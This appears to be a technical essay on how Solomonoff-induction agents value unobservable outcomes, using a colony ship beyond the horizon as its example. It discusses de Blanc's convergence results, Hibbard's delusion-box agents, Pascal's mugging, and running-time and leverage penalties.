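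The method has a problem with outcomes the agent can't observe. Suppose a colony has an even chance of living or dying after it crosses the horizon. In a very simple model, neither state ever changes again or affects an observation, so swapping "alive" and "dead" leaves every transition and output the same. The criterion then gives the correct translation and the reversed one the same score, and the reversed one would make the agent prefer a dead colony. A more detailed model would help, because living colonies change in ways that dead ones don't. But if a program computes only what can reach Earth, it contains no state of the colony to translate, even if its laws imply that the colonists exist.

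De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids all this because its goals refer only to its observations. He still finds that solution unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world and use reward only as a stand-in for those effects.

Hibbard proposes that designers describe what they care about in words, pictures or measurements, and that the agent match the description to something in the model it learns. In his example, the world has three true-or-false variables, and the agent observes two of them. Its utility is 1 when its action matches the third. The agent can also use a "delusion box" to set its own observations, but it has no reason to, because false observations would make its guesses about the third variable worse.

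The agent can't see this third variable immediately, but its value appears in another variable one step later. The example therefore shows how to care about things that observations reveal indirectly, which is easier than caring about a colony that sends no evidence. Hibbard's agent also decides abruptly because it uses a single program. If Keep had 49 percent of the weight and Delete 51 percent, the agent would treat the colonists as nonexistent, however many there might be.

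This approach has limits even with observable facts. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that errors in the learned model cause errors in the utility, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that some utility functions over states directly assign high utility to self-delusion.

### Agents that seek knowledge

How the weight is divided between Keep and Delete also makes no difference to a knowledge-seeking agent. In the version that Hibbard takes from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the utility of a history at a fixed future time is minus its prior probability, so the agent prefers histories it considers improbable. That probability is a sum over programs, so only the combined weight of Keep and Delete matters. Suppose the agent can watch ten flips of a fair coin or a screen that will certainly show ten zeros. If we leave out the factor for its past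 history, the expected utility is $-1/1024$ for the coin and $-1$ for the screen, so it watches the coin. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent won't consistently use a delusion box, because it can predict what the box will show.

Another kind of agent values information about its hypotheses, measured by how far it expects observations to shift the hypotheses' weights. Every observation multiplies the weights of Keep and Delete by the same factor, so this agent wouldn't give up anything to learn about the ship either. But its behavior does depend on how the same prior is written.

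How much an agent expects to learn about its hypotheses from the source that flips a coin once to choose between two behaviours depends on how its prior divides the weight. If the prior treats the source as a single hypothesis, the agent expects to learn nothing. If the prior instead gives half the weight to each behaviour as a separate hypothesis, the agent expects to learn one bit in the long run. With a third of the weight on the coin-flipping source and a third on each behaviour, it expects to learn 2/3 of a bit. If the agent could instead run a different experiment with an expected gain of 0.8 bits, it would choose to observe the source only under the half-and-half prior, although all three priors give the same predictions. This supports the suspicion, raised in the discussion of Lang's post, that agents shouldn't use these weights directly.

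### Very large hidden populations

So far the launch has brought at most 1,000 units, but a short program can describe a far larger benefit. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ is a tower of exponents with that many threes. In *Pascal’s Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people.

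The stranger's story needs a lot of code, so its weight is tiny, but the number of people far more than makes up for that. A threat to $10^{100}$ people would become negligible only if the story took well over 332 bits, since $2^{332}$ is about $10^{100}$. For a googolplex of people, which is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros, the story would have to take about $3.3\times10^{100}$ bits to offset the number, although the number has a very short description.

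One reader objected that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. With numbers this large, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities determines the decision.

The colony ship raises the same problem without a stranger. Suppose a program called Bloom has 500 bits more than Keep, and in it the launch leads to $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ happy lives beyond the horizon. Another program, Blight, has 501 extra bits, and in it the launch leads to as many miserable lives. If these lives count equally for and against the launch, Bloom and Blight together favor it by

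$$\left(2^{-500}-2^{-501}\right)\times 3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3=2^{-501}\times3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$$

times the weight of Keep. This is vastly more than any ordinary cost or benefit. On a machine where Blight is a bit shorter than Bloom, the same calculation forbids the launch. Both programs print the same observations as Keep, so no evidence can ever help.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives a general result that covers these examples. In its setting, an agent gives an input to an unknown computable function and receives utility that depends on the output. Let $B(n)$ be the largest output that any of the first $n$ programs gives for that input; it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If the prior never falls below some positive computable function, the probabilities of suitably chosen hypotheses can't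 shrink fast enough to offset this growth. When a computable utility function is unbounded, infinitely many hypotheses consistent with the data so far therefore have a probability times utility with an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum can't converge. Such a function has well-defined expectations only if it is bounded.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that interact with their surroundings. If utility depends on observations and a computer can find histories of ever higher utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. De Blanc notes that this doesn't cover utilities that depend on anything besides observations.

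The argument extends to hidden people, however, if the agent can recognize them and values them in proportion to their number. Suppose we modify Keep to use every second step to run program number $n$. If that program halts with an output $N$ and the ship has left, the modified Keep computes $N$ colonists beyond the horizon. This adds only the description of $n$ plus a constant to the code's length, but $N$ can be as large as $B(n)$. The expected benefit of launching therefore diverges within a single equivalence class.

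De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest remedy. If no outcome can be worth more than a million units, Bloom contributes at most $2^{-500}$ million units. But the agent must then be nearly indifferent between very large populations of different sizes. De Blanc also suggests considering fewer hypotheses or using an uncomputable utility function that grows slowly enough.

### Charging for time or for influence

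A charge of $1/t$ for running time repairs part of the problem. Suppose Keep prints our observations in $2^{300}$ steps and computing one life takes at least $2^{80}$ steps. A program that computes $N$ lives before printing needs at least $2^{80}N$ steps. If it also has $n$ more bits of code than Keep, its weight under the Kt variant is at most

$$2^{-n}\times\frac{2^{300}}{2^{80}N}$$

times that of Keep. Multiplying by $N$ gives at most $2^{220-n}$ expected lives, however large $N$ is. For Bloom, with 500 extra bits, this is $2^{-280}$. The total over all programs of this kind is finite as well, by Kraft's inequality. It may still be very large, because a story that takes only 20 bits could contribute up to $2^{200}$ lives.

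The repair fails if a program like Defer computes the $N$ colonists after printing our observations. Its weight is then about $2^{-n-1}$ times Keep's. This weight doesn't depend on $N$, so the sum diverges again.

The penalty on computation also fails if utility depends on a number the agent reads. Writing a number of $k$ digits takes only about $k$ steps, so the penalty reduces the weight of a hypothesis with utility up to $10^k$ by a factor of only roughly $k$. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky calls penalizing time and space "a hack that solves the problem" and doubts that it is true. Such a penalty might lead us to believe that galaxies are only lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation.

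The economist Robin Hanson proposed a leverage penalty instead, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Pascal's Muggle*. Among $N$ people, only a few can be in a position to decide the fate of all $N$, so the probability of a hypothesis that puts you in that position should be divided by about $N$. The penalty applies to influence, so a large population that nobody can affect remains as probable as before. The next table compares the largest contributions to the expected number of lives, relative to the weight of Keep, when a program has $n$ extra bits and your choice decides the fate of $N$ people.

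| Prior | Lives computed before our observations | Lives computed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | $N\times2^{-n}$ | $N\times2^{-n}$ |
| Length and running time | $2^{220-n}$ | $N\times2^{-n-1}$ |
| Length and leverage | About $2^{-n}$ | About $2^{-n}$ |

Yudkowsky worries that such a penalty could make us ignore good evidence. If the stranger opened a fiery gap in the sky, an agent that gave the offer a prior probability of one in a googolplex would still not believe it, because human senses could not take in the roughly $10^{100}$ bits of evidence needed to overcome that prior. The agent would also have to reject a well-tested theory of dark energy if the theory implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

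Smaller leverage penalties are easier to overcome with evidence. If $10^{11}$ humans are responsible for $10^{80}$ future centuries of life, Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of them at around $10^{-68}$. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes supply far more than that in a second. He isn't fully satisfied with penalizing both complexity and leverage, but he doesn't see a better candidate.

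His answer about evidence doesn't work for the ship. Suppose one person decides whether to launch, and $10^{15}$ people will live in the colony. The leverage penalty divides Keep's weight by $10^{15}$ but leaves Delete's unchanged, so Delete outweighs Keep by about 910 to one. Observations at the launch site can't reverse these odds, because both programs predict them equally well. The expected number of colonists is about 1.1 trillion and can't exceed $2^{40}$, however large the colony would be. The launch may still be worthwhile, but this limit comes entirely from the length of the erasing rule.

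### Whether good prediction is enough

Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction would do as well in practice as any other agent we could build, even if it lacked what we would consider correct beliefs. The answer is no for an agent that cares about things it cannot observe. Two such agents can make the same forecasts forever and still choose differently about the ship if they divide the weight between Keep and Delete differently. If the colonists would go on existing, the agent that stays loses 999 units, and the bound on prediction errors does not limit that loss.

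Dai also asks what the theory implies about whether our universe has a creator or is a simulation. One reader answered that it has no implications for a simulation whose makers never interfere. That answer is reasonable for someone who only makes predictions, but it doesn't help an agent that cares about the simulators' welfare, because that agent has to act on some view about them.

Another of Dai's problems involves devices that no computer could imitate. A reader discussed aliens who claim to have a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any program will eventually stop. No hypothesis in Solomonoff induction can compute all of the oracle's answers. The reader argued that Solomonoff induction can still learn to rely on what the aliens say, predicting that a program will never stop if they have said so. This may be enough for prediction. But if the colonists' lives depended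 on uncomputable physics beyond the horizon, no program would compute them, and an agent that counts only the people its programs compute would give them no value, however good its predictions were.

Dai's argument from Berry's paradox leads to a similar problem with large numbers. For any probability distribution $P$ over the positive whole numbers, let $x$ be the smallest number with a probability below $1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3)$. This description of $x$ is short, so Dai thinks a good prior should give $x$ much more weight than $P$ does. A reader replied that the description doesn't count, because no program can use it to compute $x$ if $P$ is uncomputable.

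The dispute hardly matters for prediction unless $x$ actually turns up, but it could matter enormously for an agent that values hidden lives. At most $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ numbers can have a probability of at least $1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3)$ under $P$, so $x$, the smallest number with a lower probability, is at most $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3+1$. A hidden population of exactly $x$ people therefore adds at most about one person to the expected total under $P$. If Dai is right that $x$ deserves a weight of, say, $2^{-200}$, and $x$ is anywhere near its upper limit, the same population outweighs everything on Earth.
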